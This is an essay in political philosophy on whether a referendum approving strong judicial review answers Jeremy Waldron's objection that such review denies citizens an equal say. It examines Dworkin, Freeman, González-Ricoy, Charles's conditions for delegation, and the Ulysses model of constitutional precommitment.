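# Whether a popular vote for judicial review answers the objection that it denies citizens equal respect

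## The objection to judicial review and the reply that the people chose it

Judicial review of legislation is the power of courts to test statutes against a constitution or a bill of rights. In the United States and many other democracies, a court that finds a violation can refuse to apply the statute, and the elected legislature cannot overrule the court by ordinary legislation. Supporters value judicial review because they think it protects individuals and unpopular minorities. Critics object that it lets a few unelected judges override the representatives of millions of people, a worry that the American legal scholar Alexander Bickel named "the counter-majoritarian difficulty". A common answer is that the people themselves gave the courts this power when they adopted their constitution. Whether that answer works depends on exactly what the critics object to. The legal philosopher Jeremy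 Waldron gives one of the clearest statements of the objection.

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, attacks only what he calls strong judicial review, under which courts can decline to apply a statute that plainly covers the case before them if they find that it violates individual rights. Lower courts then follow the precedent, so the statute has no practical effect even if it is never repealed. Under weak judicial review, courts examine statutes for violations of rights but must go on applying them. British judges can issue a "declaration of incompatibility" under the Human Rights Act 1998, which leaves the statute in force but lets a minister use a fast-track procedure to change it. New Zealand's courts must prefer a reading of a statute that respects rights where its words allow one, but may not set the statute aside. Canada falls in between, because its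 courts can refuse to apply a statute, but a legislature can shield one from review by declaring that it operates "notwithstanding" certain rights in the Canadian Charter. Waldron counted Canada as a strong system in 2006 because legislatures so rarely used this override.

### A losing citizen's two questions

Ronald Dworkin gives the example of a legislature of about five hundred members that passes a law against burning the national flag. Dworkin, an American legal philosopher who defends judicial review, is Waldron's main opponent in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*. People who care about free speech can disagree about this law. Some think flag burning is exactly the sort of political expression the right exists to protect. Others think a community may shield one shared symbol so long as everyone remains free to voice any opinion by other means. Their disagreement is reasonable,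 in that it persists among people who reason in good faith and take rights seriously. Suppose a protester challenges the law, and the country's highest court strikes it down by five votes to four.

A citizen who supported the law can ask the court why these nine people should decide the matter and, even if they should, why the four judges who agreed with her did not get more weight.

Waldron first asks the same questions about legislatures. If the citizen had lost there instead, she could ask why five hundred politicians should settle a question about everybody's rights. Waldron answers that she and every other adult had an equal part in choosing them through fair elections. She could also ask why the legislators on her side did not get more weight. He answers that the legislature decides by majority, which favours neither outcome in advance, treats the participants as equals, and gives each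 opinion the greatest weight it can have while every other opinion has the same.

A theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952 supports this last claim. May showed that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a result (allowing for ties), ignores who cast which vote, treats the two options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Giving some people two votes makes it matter who cast which vote, and requiring a two-thirds majority for change favours the status quo, which can then win with minority support.

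The argument so far may show that citizens have a claim to equal treatment, but it does not explain why legislators have one among themselves. Waldron replies that majority voting in elections, followed by majority voting in the chamber, comes reasonably close to a majority vote of the whole citizenry. But where two parties contest districts of equal size, one of them can win a bare majority of the seats with little more than a quarter of the votes. Waldron's defence is that legitimacy requires only reasonable fairness, and that a healthy democracy keeps its electoral system under review, as New Zealand did when it moved to proportional representation in 1993. He also limits his argument to decisions about general rules, which include the flag law. A majority vote would be a terrible way to choose which passenger must leave an overcrowded lifeboat, but a fair way to choose between rules for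 deciding, such as drawing straws or sending the oldest.

So legislators can reply to the citizen that millions of others could make the same complaint, and that the system gives each of them as much say as is compatible with an equal say for the rest.

The judges have much less to tell her. In the United States the president nominates the justices and the Senate confirms them, which gives them some electoral connection. Waldron grants this but calls it "a staggeringly inadequate response", because justices never have to face the voters, as legislators regularly do. The judges have even more trouble answering the citizen's other question. They also decided by majority vote, but the fairness argument for majority voting applies to people who have a moral claim to be equals in the decision. Judges represent nobody. They take part because of the function they perform, and that function does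 not entitle each of them to an equal share of power over the country's flag law.

A defender of the court might appeal to accuracy instead of fairness. According to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem, if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them. Nine judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time will reach the right answer by majority about 73 per cent of the time. But the theorem favours larger groups, as Waldron points out. A chamber of 501 legislators who are each right only 52 per cent of the time will reach the right answer by majority about 81 per cent of the time. Legislators who follow a party line are not judging independently, so this does not prove that legislatures are wiser. But a court cannot defend its five-to-four votes with the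 theorem alone.

The remaining complaint is about the citizen's standing. Waldron's earlier book *Law and Disagreement* (1999) traces it to the idea of rights itself. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review essay on the book, explains that regarding people as holders of rights means trusting them to think responsibly about how their own interests relate to those of others. It is odd to trust people in this way and then refuse to let them settle what their rights are. The equal-respect objection is therefore that strong judicial review wrongs citizens by denying them an equal say in settling reasonable disagreements about rights.

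Merely losing a vote is not a wrong of this kind. The objection applies even if the judges were right about flags, because citizens who opposed the ban and welcome the ruling had no more say in it than citizens who supported the ban. Waldron separates the content of a decision from the way it is made by imagining that the British Queen, tired of her politicians' dithering, decrees a new electoral system that happens to be more democratic than the old one. The new system would be an improvement, but the country would have lost something in the way it was adopted.

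### Where the objection applies

Waldron intends his argument for societies that meet four conditions:

1. Democratic institutions are in reasonably good working order, including a legislature that all adults have the right to elect.
2. Courts are in good order too. They are independent, and they do not owe their position to popular election.
3. Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
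4. They nevertheless disagree, substantially and in good faith, about what those rights require.

Many societies don't meet these conditions, and some of the most familiar arguments for courts concern those societies. In 1938 the US Supreme Court suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might disable the political processes that ordinarily protect them. Waldron accepts that his argument fails in such a society, but adds that judicial review might fail there too if the judges share the prejudice. The reply that the people chose judicial review therefore matters most where all four conditions hold. Elsewhere, defenders of the courts may not need that reply, because they can point to broken legislatures or hostile majorities.

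For Waldron, a procedure's legitimacy is what allows people to accept a decision they think is wrong. He treats legitimacy as partly comparative, so showing that a court has some democratic credentials does not answer the objection if another available body has much better ones. He also agrees that outcomes matter. If one institution were clearly better at working out what rights people have, that would weigh "very heavily indeed" in its favour.

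Waldron does not think courts have shown any such superiority, because judges spend so much effort on texts and precedents. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion case, ran to some fifty pages, but he finds only a few paragraphs in it on the moral questions. When British members of Parliament debated abortion in 1966, they spent nearly all of about a hundred pages of the official record on those questions. This comparison rests on one judgment and one debate, and the House of Commons had suspended party discipline for the occasion. It supports his more cautious verdict, that the argument from outcomes is inconclusive, better than a general ranking of legislatures above courts. The case therefore depends on process, where he thinks nearly all the reasons favour legislatures.

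### The ratification reply

Hickey (2022), in *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*, defends judicial review but agrees with its critics that legitimacy comes first in the design of institutions. In this view, justice concerns the content of the laws, while legitimacy concerns how they are made and what gives a state the right to enforce them. Hickey borrows a comparison from the political philosopher A. John Simmons, in which an insurance company may be efficient and generous but still has no right to force anyone to become a customer. By the same reasoning, a court's good decisions do not give it the right to make them.

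A popular vote for judicial review might answer the objection that it denies citizens equal respect. The ratification reply holds that judicial review is democratically legitimate where the people themselves adopted it by founding or amending a constitution. If a citizen asks why nine judges should decide about flags, defenders of this reply can answer that she and her fellow citizens decided, with one vote each, that the judges should.

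Freeman (1990), in *Constitutional democracy and the legitimacy of judicial review*, supplies the theory behind this answer. Critics of judicial review usually think of democracy as a form of government, defined by equal political rights and majority rule. Freeman, drawing on the social contract tradition of Locke, Rousseau, Kant and Rawls, thinks of it more basically as a form of sovereignty, in which authority belongs originally to all citizens as equals. They exercise that authority through their constituent power, which is the power to make or replace a constitution and differs from the powers officials and voters hold under one. Free and equal citizens could use this power to choose judicial review as one way to protect their equal basic rights. Freeman calls this a "shared precommitment", a decision now to prevent or hinder certain decisions later.

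The reply is stronger when it rests on Waldron's own premises. People disagree about procedures as well as about substantive questions such as flag burning, and someone has to settle both kinds of disagreement. Waldron rejects the idea that citizens are competent to judge questions of substance but should leave constitutional design to people who know better. "Democracy is in part about democracy", he writes, and the form of their own government is among the first things on which people demand a voice. If majority decision is a fair way to settle whether people may burn flags, it is hard to see why it would be an unfair way to settle who decides that question. A critic who tells voters that they may not empower a court seems to show them the same disrespect that the critic accuses judges of showing.

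A referendum also involves a real choice, at least for those who voted yes, whereas Freeman describes what free and equal persons *could* choose. Hickey reports Simmons's view that hypothetical choices have a different moral force from real ones. A person constrained only by her own past choices has little reason to feel that outsiders are imposing on her, even if she chose unwisely, but an appeal to what she ought to have chosen can sound paternalistic.

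The reply depends on what the people chose, because approving a bill of rights is different from approving a court's final authority to interpret it. New Zealand has a bill of rights but doesn't give its courts that authority. Its Bill of Rights Act 1990 lists rights and expressly forbids the courts to refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with them. Voters who endorse a promise of free speech have not thereby said who should decide what free speech requires when people disagree. Someone must decide, because, as *Liberal Constitutionalism and Democratic Reason* notes in its discussion of judicial review, general rights need further specification before anyone can apply them to particular cases.

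Waldron's short answer to the reply relies on this gap. He rejects the suggestion that judges merely enforce what the people decided when they adopted a bill of rights, because the abstract terms of such a document are at most "popularly selected sites for disputes". The people of the imagined country chose to argue about flag-burning under the heading of free speech, but they did not decide whether it was protected, so the five judges in the majority cannot claim to be carrying out a popular decision about it. This is a good answer where the voters approved only a list of rights. It is less effective where the ballot paper stated plainly that the court would have the last word. Those voters did say who should settle the disputes, so a critic needs a further argument to object in that case.

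### Three questions about any such vote

If the people of the flag-burning country approved that proposal in a referendum, their vote would not necessarily make the arrangement democratic. A fair vote can set up undemocratic institutions, as when an electorate votes for a dictator. Popular sovereignty is the principle that the people may choose their form of government, democratic or not. That principle may be enough to explain why officials should respect the court's authority. But it does not show that citizens living under the court have an equal say about rights, and the lack of an equal say was the citizen's complaint.

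Another difficulty is that if the referendum took place sixty years before the flag ruling, the citizen may not have been born. She can campaign for an amendment, but amending a constitution usually takes more than a simple majority, so the earlier decision has an advantage over hers. *Between Facts and Norms*, a Boston Review essay on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, describes one dimension of political freedom as "authoring the laws you live by". The voters of sixty years ago were authors in that sense. Does their vote bind people who came later, and if so, for how long?

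Finally, supporters of the arrangement must justify it to those who opposed it. Suppose the referendum was recent and passed by 60 per cent to 40, and the citizen voted no. She had an equal say in that decision, and the majority can give her the answer that legislators give anyone who is outvoted. But someone who loses a vote on an ordinary law can try to win the next one. Having lost the vote about who decides, she can no longer help settle the question of flags by voting, or those of abortion and hate speech if they come before the court. The majority gave up the same power, but by choice. Its members owe her a reason why their votes could take away her say on those matters as well as their own.

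## Britain's proposed bill of rights and the vote for a dictator

For most of the twentieth century Britain had no modern bill of rights. In a short book, *A Bill of Rights for Britain* (1990), Dworkin argued that it should adopt one that judges could enforce. Fabre cites the book as an example of an increasingly common argument. One objection was that the change would make Britain less democratic, and Dworkin replied partly by citing an opinion poll.

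In 1986, 71 per cent of British people believed that a bill of rights would improve their democracy. According to González-Ricoy's *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (2013), Dworkin used this figure in *Freedom's Law* (1996), two years before Parliament passed the Human Rights Act. Dworkin argued that since the great majority of the British wanted a bill of rights, having one would not impoverish their democracy.

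A poll alone is weak support for this. Critics complain that a bill of rights stops temporary majorities from getting their way, and the people who gave that answer in 1986 were a temporary majority too. If their opinion was enough to give judges power over legislation, the opposite opinion in a later poll should be enough to take it away. Dworkin therefore took the poll only as a sign of what the British might really want, and thought the country should debate the proposal intensely before adopting it. If support lasted through that debate, the British would have shown that they endorsed the need for a bill of rights. The democratic objection would then be self-defeating, because anyone who still made it in the people's name would be objecting to what the people had decided after long thought.

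The 71 per cent favoured a bill of rights, which need not include strong judicial review, as the Human Rights Act later showed. A thesis by Jacob Charles, discussed below, describes what appears to be the same figure as support for strong judicial review, which goes further than the belief Dworkin reported. Dworkin's argument would be most challenging if the proposal had stated plainly that a court would have the last word and if support had survived the debate he wanted, but Waldron's answer is meant to work even in that case.

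### Waldron's vote for a dictator

In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron imagines a people who vote to experiment with dictatorship. Democratic principles might give us a reason to let them do it, he writes, but "it would not follow that dictatorship is democratic". The argument takes him only a few lines. It grants the other side's assumption and draws an absurd result from it:

1. Assume that whatever a people adopts by democratic means is democratic for that reason.
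2. A people could adopt a dictatorship by democratic means.
3. Their dictatorship would then be democratic.
4. But no dictatorship is democratic, however it came to power.
5. So the assumption is false.

González-Ricoy makes much the same argument, using the example of a vote to disenfranchise a group of citizens. A vote to let a president hold office for life would work just as well.

People have long worried about votes of this kind. Charles (2013) begins *The Proceduralist Case for Judicial Review*, a master's thesis at Duke University, with Thomas Jefferson's remark that "An elective despotism was not the government we fought for". He also cites the view that attacks on majority rule grew more determined after a constitutionally chosen ruler set up a dictatorship in Weimar Germany.

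Dworkin's period of debate doesn't weaken the argument, because a people could deliberate for years, with good information and a full turnout, and still choose a dictator. They would have chosen democratically, but they would then live under a dictatorship.

The political scientist Herbert McClosky argued in 1949 that a majority gets its power from the principle of majority rule and so cannot use that power to abolish the principle. On this view, a majority cannot validly vote for a dictator. But the argument is awkward for a defender of courts, because a vote for strong judicial review also takes some questions away from majorities. McClosky's limit might therefore rule out part of what Dworkin wanted.

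Waldron says the mistake is to confuse the reasons for carrying out a proposal with "the character of the proposal ...". Suppose the members of a club vote unanimously to let its founder pick the committee every year. Their vote is a good reason to let the founder do so, but a member who says that the club no longer elects its committee is still right.

The same distinction separates popular sovereignty, the people's right to choose a form of government, from democracy, which is one of the forms they may choose. People designing a constitution could choose monarchy, oligarchy, democracy or some mixture of them, and if they all chose monarchy, their government would still be a monarchy rather than a democracy. On this view, whether a constitution is democratic depends on whether, once it is in place, all citizens can vote, their votes count equally, and the majority decides when they disagree.

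Waldron writes that if the people want a regime of constitutional rights, "that is what they should ...". Charles quotes an earlier version of the passage from 1993, in which Waldron adds that democracy requires this.

This concedes a lot to Dworkin, because after a clear vote for strong judicial review, Parliament could not refuse to set up the court on the ground that courts are undemocratic. Waldron could campaign against the proposal, but if he lost he would accept that the people should have their court. He would still say that they had made their country less democratic. A citizen who later complained that she had no say on flag burning would be right, even though her fellow citizens had been entitled to give that decision to judges.

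The example of the dictator removes only one reason for calling strong judicial review democratic, which is that citizens voted for it. It does not show that a court resembles a dictator. To show that the court is undemocratic, Waldron still needs his two questions about why the judges should decide and why the judges who agreed with the citizen did not get more weight.

He also needs an answer to the claim that a court can make a country more democratic by protecting the right to vote or the right to criticise the government. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* explains how he weighs such cases. When a court decides well about a democratic right, the content of the law improves, but something is lost in how the country made the decision. When the court decides badly, there is a loss on both counts. When an elected legislature decides badly, the content of the law is worse, but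 citizens can at least tell themselves that "they made their own mistake about democracy".

By this measure a dictatorship is far worse than a court, because people under a dictator lose that comfort on every question, from taxes to war, while people under a court lose it only on questions of constitutional rights. The legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh, whom Charles quotes, makes a similar point against Waldron's talk of "judicial aristocracy". She argues that aristocracy is a complete form of government, whereas judicial review covers a limited range of issues and can be one element of a democratic system.

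A people could vote for a dictator as well as for a court, so defenders of courts need another way to distinguish the two. Lever's *Democracy and Judicial Review* discusses two defenders who point to features of the courts themselves. Corey Brettschneider says that judicial review aims at democratic outcomes while preserving popular participation. Christopher Eisgruber points out that elected representatives choose American judges, mainly on political grounds. Lever finds these views attractive but thinks they depend on the doubtful claim that judges are more likely than legislators to protect fundamental rights. Neither view, as she presents it, depends on a popular vote. If a court's purpose and the way its judges are chosen are enough to distinguish it from a benevolent dictatorship, Dworkin did not need to rely on the 71 per cent.

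### Rights that a vote can make democratic

González-Ricoy thinks Waldron is only partly right. He argues that when people call a law democratic, they are describing either its content or how the country adopted it, depending on the law.

In his terms, political rights make up the form of government itself. For democracy, he borrows a list from Rosa Luxemburg, who criticised the Bolsheviks for suspending civil liberties. The list includes general elections and freedom of the press, assembly and speech. Non-political rights have no such connection to the form of government. His examples are reproductive, environmental and linguistic rights, and the right not to be tortured.

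Someone who says that Belgium's electoral law is democratic probably means that seats are proportional to votes, that voting is compulsory, or that voters can choose among a party's candidates. One could check the claim by reading the law, without finding out how Belgium adopted it.

Postwar Japan is a harder test because the Allies largely imposed its 1947 constitution, which was a plainly undemocratic way to adopt it. Yet the constitution gives the people an inalienable right to choose and dismiss their public officials, and it forbids denying anyone the vote because of race, creed, sex or property. González-Ricoy concludes that the electoral law based on it was still democratic.

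Spain adopted a law on banning political parties through a good procedure, but the law's content was disputed. In 2002 large majorities in both chambers of parliament, with strong public support, passed the law, which allowed bans on parties associated with terrorism. The following year the Supreme Court outlawed the Basque separatist party Batasuna, which had roughly 200,000 voters. Critics said that Spain had in effect disenfranchised those voters, while supporters said that it had protected its democracy from enemies within. Both sides argued mainly about what the law did, and its supporters did not generally appeal to the size of the parliamentary majority.

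All these examples support Waldron. If a country's electoral law can be democratic without a democratic origin, and a law can be undemocratic despite having one, then the origin of a law on political rights does not determine whether the law is democratic.

The content of some other laws, such as a ban on nuclear energy, does not make a country more or less democratic. Italian voters adopted such a ban in a referendum in 1987 and ratified it in another in 2011. A person who calls the ban democratic must be thinking of the referendums, and could defend the claim by showing that turnout was high, voters had reliable information, and clear majorities supported the ban.

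The Japanese constitution also bans forced marriage. This is a good rule, but on González-Ricoy's account it was not a democratic one, because the Japanese people did not choose it. Yet he calls the constitution's electoral provisions democratic, even though the same occupiers imposed them. In his view, political rights are democratic because of their content alone, while non-political rights are democratic mainly because of how people adopted them.

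So Waldron generalised too far. A vote cannot make a dictatorship democratic, but it doesn't follow that a vote cannot make a nuclear ban democratic. Nor does it follow for a right to privacy or clean air that the people adopt by broad agreement after wide participation and serious discussion. In Dworkin's British example, a popular vote would have added nothing to the democratic standing of the right to vote, but it could have given democratic standing to a right to privacy.

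González-Ricoy considers the objection that "democratic" is the wrong word for non-political laws, as "fast" is the wrong word for a weightlifter. He replies that people often do describe such laws as democratic or undemocratic, and that they care which because they think it affects whether a law is legitimate. He also admits that content can sometimes matter, since people say that cheap clothes shops have "democratised" fashion. He therefore claims only that adoption is the *main* thing that determines whether non-political rights are democratic.

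A more serious difficulty is how to classify rights that people need to take part in politics. A woman whose family can force her to marry may not be free to vote or speak as she wishes. If so, Japan's ban on forced marriage helps to make democracy work, and its content counts in its favour however Japan adopted it. Habermas treats all basic rights as preconditions of this sort. González-Ricoy thinks this goes too far, because protection against technological risks, for example, seems independent of the democratic process. But he accepts that the boundary depends on how one defines democracy, which is itself disputed.

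These points do not yet answer the citizen's complaint about judges. González-Ricoy defines a constitutional right as one that a country both entrenches in a rigid constitution and protects through judicial review. So when he asks whether the right to privacy is democratic, he is asking two questions, one about privacy and one about courts.

Suppose a British referendum had put the right and the court's power in separate clauses. One clause gives everyone a right to privacy. Another says that a court may set aside any statute that violates this right, and that Parliament may not overrule the court. The privacy clause is non-political, so a vote could make it democratic. But the court clause settles who makes binding decisions, much as an electoral law does. González-Ricoy himself agrees with Waldron that a form of government, including its decision-making procedures, is democratic only because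 of its internal features. By that standard, the vote does not make the court clause democratic, so it leaves the citizen's complaint about the court unanswered.

He does not address this problem among the objections he answers. He comes closest to a reply earlier, when he says that judicial review of non-political rights need not be undemocratic, because it protects the result of a process far more democratic than ordinary lawmaking.

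The strength of this reply depends on how much the voters decided. If voters approve a constitution that bans nuclear power stations and parliament licenses one anyway, judges who cancel the licence are carrying out the voters' decision rather than making their own. Rights to privacy and free speech are much less specific. A right to privacy might cover abortion, encrypted messages or a politician's medical records, and it is hard to describe judges who choose among these readings as protecting the result of the vote.

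The reply also gives odd results. Even a model referendum would not answer the objection when the court ruled on flag burning, because freedom of speech is on Luxemburg's list of political rights, but it might when the same judges ruled on abortion, because reproductive rights are non-political. A citizen who objected to both rulings would have the same complaint each time, that nine people had decided a question on which she deserved an equal say. It is difficult to see why the vote should answer her in one case but not in the other. People would also dispute which rights are political, and a court with the last word would presumably settle those disputes too.

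### Three conditions for giving power away

Charles instead argues that a majority's decision to adopt judicial review can be *legitimate*, meaning that citizens have a reason to accept the decision even if they disagree with it, though other reasons may sometimes outweigh this one. He agrees with Waldron that something is not democratic just because a majority chose it, and he leaves to others the question of how democratic judicial review is.

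His argument is meant for proceduralists, who think a decision gets its authority from being made fairly. The elected dictator is a special difficulty for them. Someone who judges political arrangements by their results can say that dictatorships turn out badly and courts turn out well, but proceduralists cannot use that answer. If a fair vote makes decisions legitimate, it seems they must accept both the dictator and the court. If they reject the dictator despite the vote, they seem to need a reason for treating the court differently.

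Charles first distinguishes decisions that leave the country's way of making laws as it was, such as setting a minimum wage, from those that change how it will make decisions from then on, such as electing a dictator. He calls a majority vote "delegation" if it gives final authority over some questions to a procedure other than majority voting, unless a simple majority can take that authority back. Strong judicial review therefore needs a special defence, but American regulatory agencies do not, since Congress can overrule them with an ordinary statute.

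A vote to delegate power can undermine its own justification. If you vote against the minimum wage and lose, the majority can tell you that everyone had an equal vote and that you may win next time. But if you vote against a dictator who wins, and a year later the dictator issues a decree you think is wrong, your neighbours can no longer defend the decree by pointing to a fair procedure, because they voted to abolish it. Charles argues that the original vote is still necessary but no longer sufficient, and that the new arrangement must also meet three conditions.

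He tests them on an imaginary state called Bathens, where an assembly decides everything by majority vote and there are no courts. The citizens first vote to have independent judges conduct criminal trials. This goes well, so they adopt a bill of rights and a constitutional court that can nullify the assembly's laws.

**The issue must be one that a majority can delegate.** Charles draws on Dworkin's distinction between policy, which concerns the goals of the whole community, and principle, which concerns the rights of individuals. He suggests that only majorities can properly settle policy, so the Bathenians could not give a board of experts the final say over all environmental matters. They could let judges decide whether a defendant is guilty, because that is a matter of principle, and he thinks they could let judges decide constitutional rights for the same reason. A dictator fails this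 condition because he takes over every issue.

Waldron would deny that rights can be handed over so easily, because he thinks they are among the questions on which citizens have the strongest claim to an equal say. Charles answers that it might be wrong to settle a question of rights by counting whether slave owners or enslaved people have more votes for their preferences. But Waldron's case concerns societies where every adult can vote and most people take rights seriously, so an example from a slave society does little to refute it. In any case, Charles doesn't rely on the distinction between policy and principle. He says an issue is delegable if some procedure besides majority voting is both fair and appropriate for deciding it. The delegability condition therefore depends on the other two.

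A procedure chosen by a fair vote must also be fair itself. In the overcrowded lifeboat, the passengers can fairly vote to draw straws, but not to choose the victim by another vote, because an unpopular passenger would be almost certain to drown. That passenger would have a good complaint despite having had an equal say in choosing the method. For the same reason, Charles argues, a majority cannot make a dictator's arbitrary will a fair procedure by voting for it, even if the dictator is kind.

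He thinks the court in Bathens is fair because it has versions of two properties that May's theorem attributes to majority rule. First, it does not matter who holds which view, so the result should stay the same if the two litigants exchange sides. Second, the procedure does not favour either outcome in advance, so each side has an equal chance to persuade judges who have not already made up their minds.

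These are good qualities in a court, but they make only the litigants equal. The protester who burned the flag and the government that prosecuted her each get a hearing. A citizen who supported the flag law does not, and neither do millions of others who care about the result. If this citizen swapped opinions with one of the five judges in the majority, the ruling would go the other way, so it matters a great deal who holds which view. Charles also leaves out another of May's properties, that one changed vote can break a tie, because he considers it less important to fairness. It may be the most important property for the equal-respect objection, since no citizen can change the ruling by changing her mind.

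His fallback argument is that even a coin toss is a fair procedure, and a court is surely no less fair. This is a low standard, which a dictator might also meet if he listened to both sides of every dispute and favoured neither.

The procedure must suit the issue. Tossing a coin in a murder trial is fair to both sides, but it is the wrong way to reach a verdict. Charles says that a suitable procedure has strengths relevant to the decision and keeps out influences that should not affect it. Criminal trials use testimony and rules of evidence for this purpose. His constitutional court publishes its reasons, deliberates, applies general principles and remains impartial, whereas legislators have constituents to please. Dictatorship fails this test because no one person's will is a suitable way to decide everything a state has to decide.

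Charles says these qualities are valuable whatever the court decides. As a proceduralist, he cannot say that they matter because they lead judges to better answers. Someone can welcome the result in *Roe v. Wade* and still think the reasoning was poor. In the lifeboat there may be no right answer about who should go overboard, but it would still be wrong to choose on the basis of friendships and grudges. These examples show that people care about more than results, but not that they would value expert legal reasoning about rights if it had no tendency to improve the answers. Many supporters of courts would find it strange to value such reasoning for its own sake.

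Charles describes an ideal court but does not say how close a real one has to come. He also considers whether a people could drift into dictatorship through a series of small votes that each look legitimate. He tentatively answers that one of the votes would hand over an issue that no majority may delegate, or would hand an issue to the wrong sort of procedure. That seems plausible, but the vote would not be easy to identify at the time.

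### What the vote adds to a fair and suitable court

The dictator and the court in Bathens both won a majority vote, so the vote cannot explain why one is legitimate and the other is not. The difference lies in the conditions of fairness and suitability, which concern how the court works. A neighbouring state might have an identical court whose judges simply claimed the power to strike down laws. That court would be just as impartial and give equally good reasons. On Charles's account, it would lack only the majority's authorisation.

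The vote is therefore somewhat like a patient's consent to surgery. A surgeon needs both training and consent, and neither can replace the other. In the same way, a vote could authorise a good court but could not make up for a bad one. This gives Dworkin some of what he wanted, because lasting public support would settle whether Britain's judges had the people's permission, but not whether strong judicial review was a fair and suitable way to decide questions of rights.

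Charles thinks his account also shows what is wrong with Waldron's. He finds it odd that Waldron could see an elected dictatorship as undemocratic and still treat the vote as a conclusive reason to set it up. But Waldron said only that democratic principles *might* give us *a* reason to allow it, so there could still be stronger reasons against it. Charles also objects that Waldron's only argument that judicial review is illegitimate is that it is undemocratic. Here Charles overlooks Waldron's central comparison, that legislators can give an outvoted citizen a much better answer than judges can. Still, Charles can explain directly why a vote does not give a dictator the right to rule, which Waldron's example was never meant to explain.

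Consent to surgery differs from a referendum because patients consent for themselves, while a majority consents on behalf of everyone. Some people will vote no because they don't think judges are well suited to deciding questions of rights, and they may be reasonable. As *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* explains, people disagree about who reasons best about rights as well as about the rights themselves. Some would trust the people with the most at stake, others would trust scholars, and others think scholarly argument gets in the way of clear thinking.

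Charles cannot say that the vote settles this disagreement too. If a majority could make a court suitable by voting that it was, a majority could do the same for a dictator, and Charles would lose his reason for rejecting one. He has to say that the court is fair and suitable whatever the voters think. To persuade the people who voted no, he must argue for the merits of courts, which Dworkin could have done without a poll.

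## Ulysses and his crew as a model for constitutions

A referendum majority consents for everyone, unlike a patient who consents to her own surgery. Some defenders of constitutions respond to this difference by treating a whole people as one person who makes plans for the future. Their favourite example is Ulysses, who had to sail past the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He wanted to hear the song, but he knew it would make him try to swim to their island without caring that he would die. So he had his crew stop their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and ordered them not to release him however much he begged.

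The comparison with government goes back at least to the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Spinoza. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster quotes Spinoza as saying that kings follow Ulysses' example when they instruct their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. The judges obey the king by ignoring such a command, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by refusing to untie him. Elster had made the story famous among political theorists with an earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*.

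People also precommit themselves in less heroic ways. In *Ulises revisitado*, the Spanish version of an essay on constitutions, Elster borrows the case of a single mother in an American city whose boyfriend invited her to a crack party on her payday. She gave a friend the money she needed for the following week's food and rent, and told the friend not to return it before Monday, no matter how much she begged.

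This arrangement leaves the mother in charge of her own life. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), the Hungarian political philosopher János Kis explains why such cases work, pointing first to what he calls "cognitive asymmetry". The mother is thinking clearly on Friday afternoon and will not be at midnight, so she can treat the afternoon's decision as her own and disown the later one. The friend also follows exact instructions. If the mother had asked her to spend the money as the friend thought best, she would have handed part of her life to someone else, even if the friend spent it wisely.

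If a constitution worked like this, the ratification reply would succeed. The judges who struck down the flag law would be like the friend who kept the money until Monday. If the citizen complained that nine people had overruled her, they could tell her that they were enforcing her own earlier decision.

### Settling a procedure and ruling out a decision

Critics ask how a government that rests on consent can keep a constitution that makes it hard for later citizens to withdraw theirs. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the American political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) tries to answer them. As Kis retells the argument, Holmes starts from the fact that a group cannot decide anything together until it has a way of deciding. If the losers of every vote could reopen the question of how to vote, no vote would settle anything. Founders who protect the basic procedures against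 easy change therefore enable later generations to act together. On this account, a people has a reason to bind itself even if it never acts rashly.

Waldron replies that this is "procedural pre-decision", not precommitment. A rule that parliament decides by majority leaves it free to ban or permit flag burning. Precommitment in the proper sense makes a particular decision less likely, as Ulysses made himself less likely to swim to the island. A clause that forbids parliament to punish political expression is a precommitment of this kind.

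Strong judicial review both settles who decides and is meant to make some decisions less likely, because the judges apply a list of rights. Holmes's argument supports only the need for some settled procedure, and a parliament with the last word is as settled a procedure as a court with the last word. In Elster's survey of amendment rules, New Zealand is the exception to the pattern that constitutions are harder to change than statutes, and it still has a working procedure for making laws.

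Holmes later rejected the comparison with Ulysses. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012), he says its main defect is that Ulysses was already a captain with an obedient crew when he gave his order. Farmers and villagers scattered along a coastline have no captain. Before they can bind themselves, they need a rule for making decisions and a way of telling who is a member, and they cannot get these by deciding together. Holmes writes that majority rule is "presupposed by, not produced by, collective choice".

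This also applies to referendums. Before the people of the flag-burning country could vote on their court, someone had to decide who could vote, what the question was, and how large a majority it needed. The vote may still have been fair, but only because everyone's vote counted equally and the majority decided. Even if an earlier vote had approved those principles, their fairness could not depend on earlier votes all the way back.

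### Who binds whom

Elster eventually decided that he had taken the comparison too seriously. His friend the historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too extreme, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

The French constitution of 1791 is one of his examples. It forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The constituent assembly remembered that Louis XVI had twice threatened it with troops in 1789. The assembly was restraining the king, rather than the king restraining himself, because he could veto laws but not the constitution.

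Elster also imagines a group of constitution-makers, 51 per cent of whom want to protect private property but expect to become a minority in the country. They adopt a clause that only a 67 per cent majority can remove. From then on, 34 per cent of voters can keep the clause against the wishes of the other 66. Elster says this is simply a case of the majority binding the minority.

The 40 per cent who voted against the court in the flag-burning country are in much the same position. They did not restrain themselves by losing the vote, even though the majority gave up its own power too. The mother in Elster's example handed over only her own wages, whereas the majority also gave up its opponents' power.

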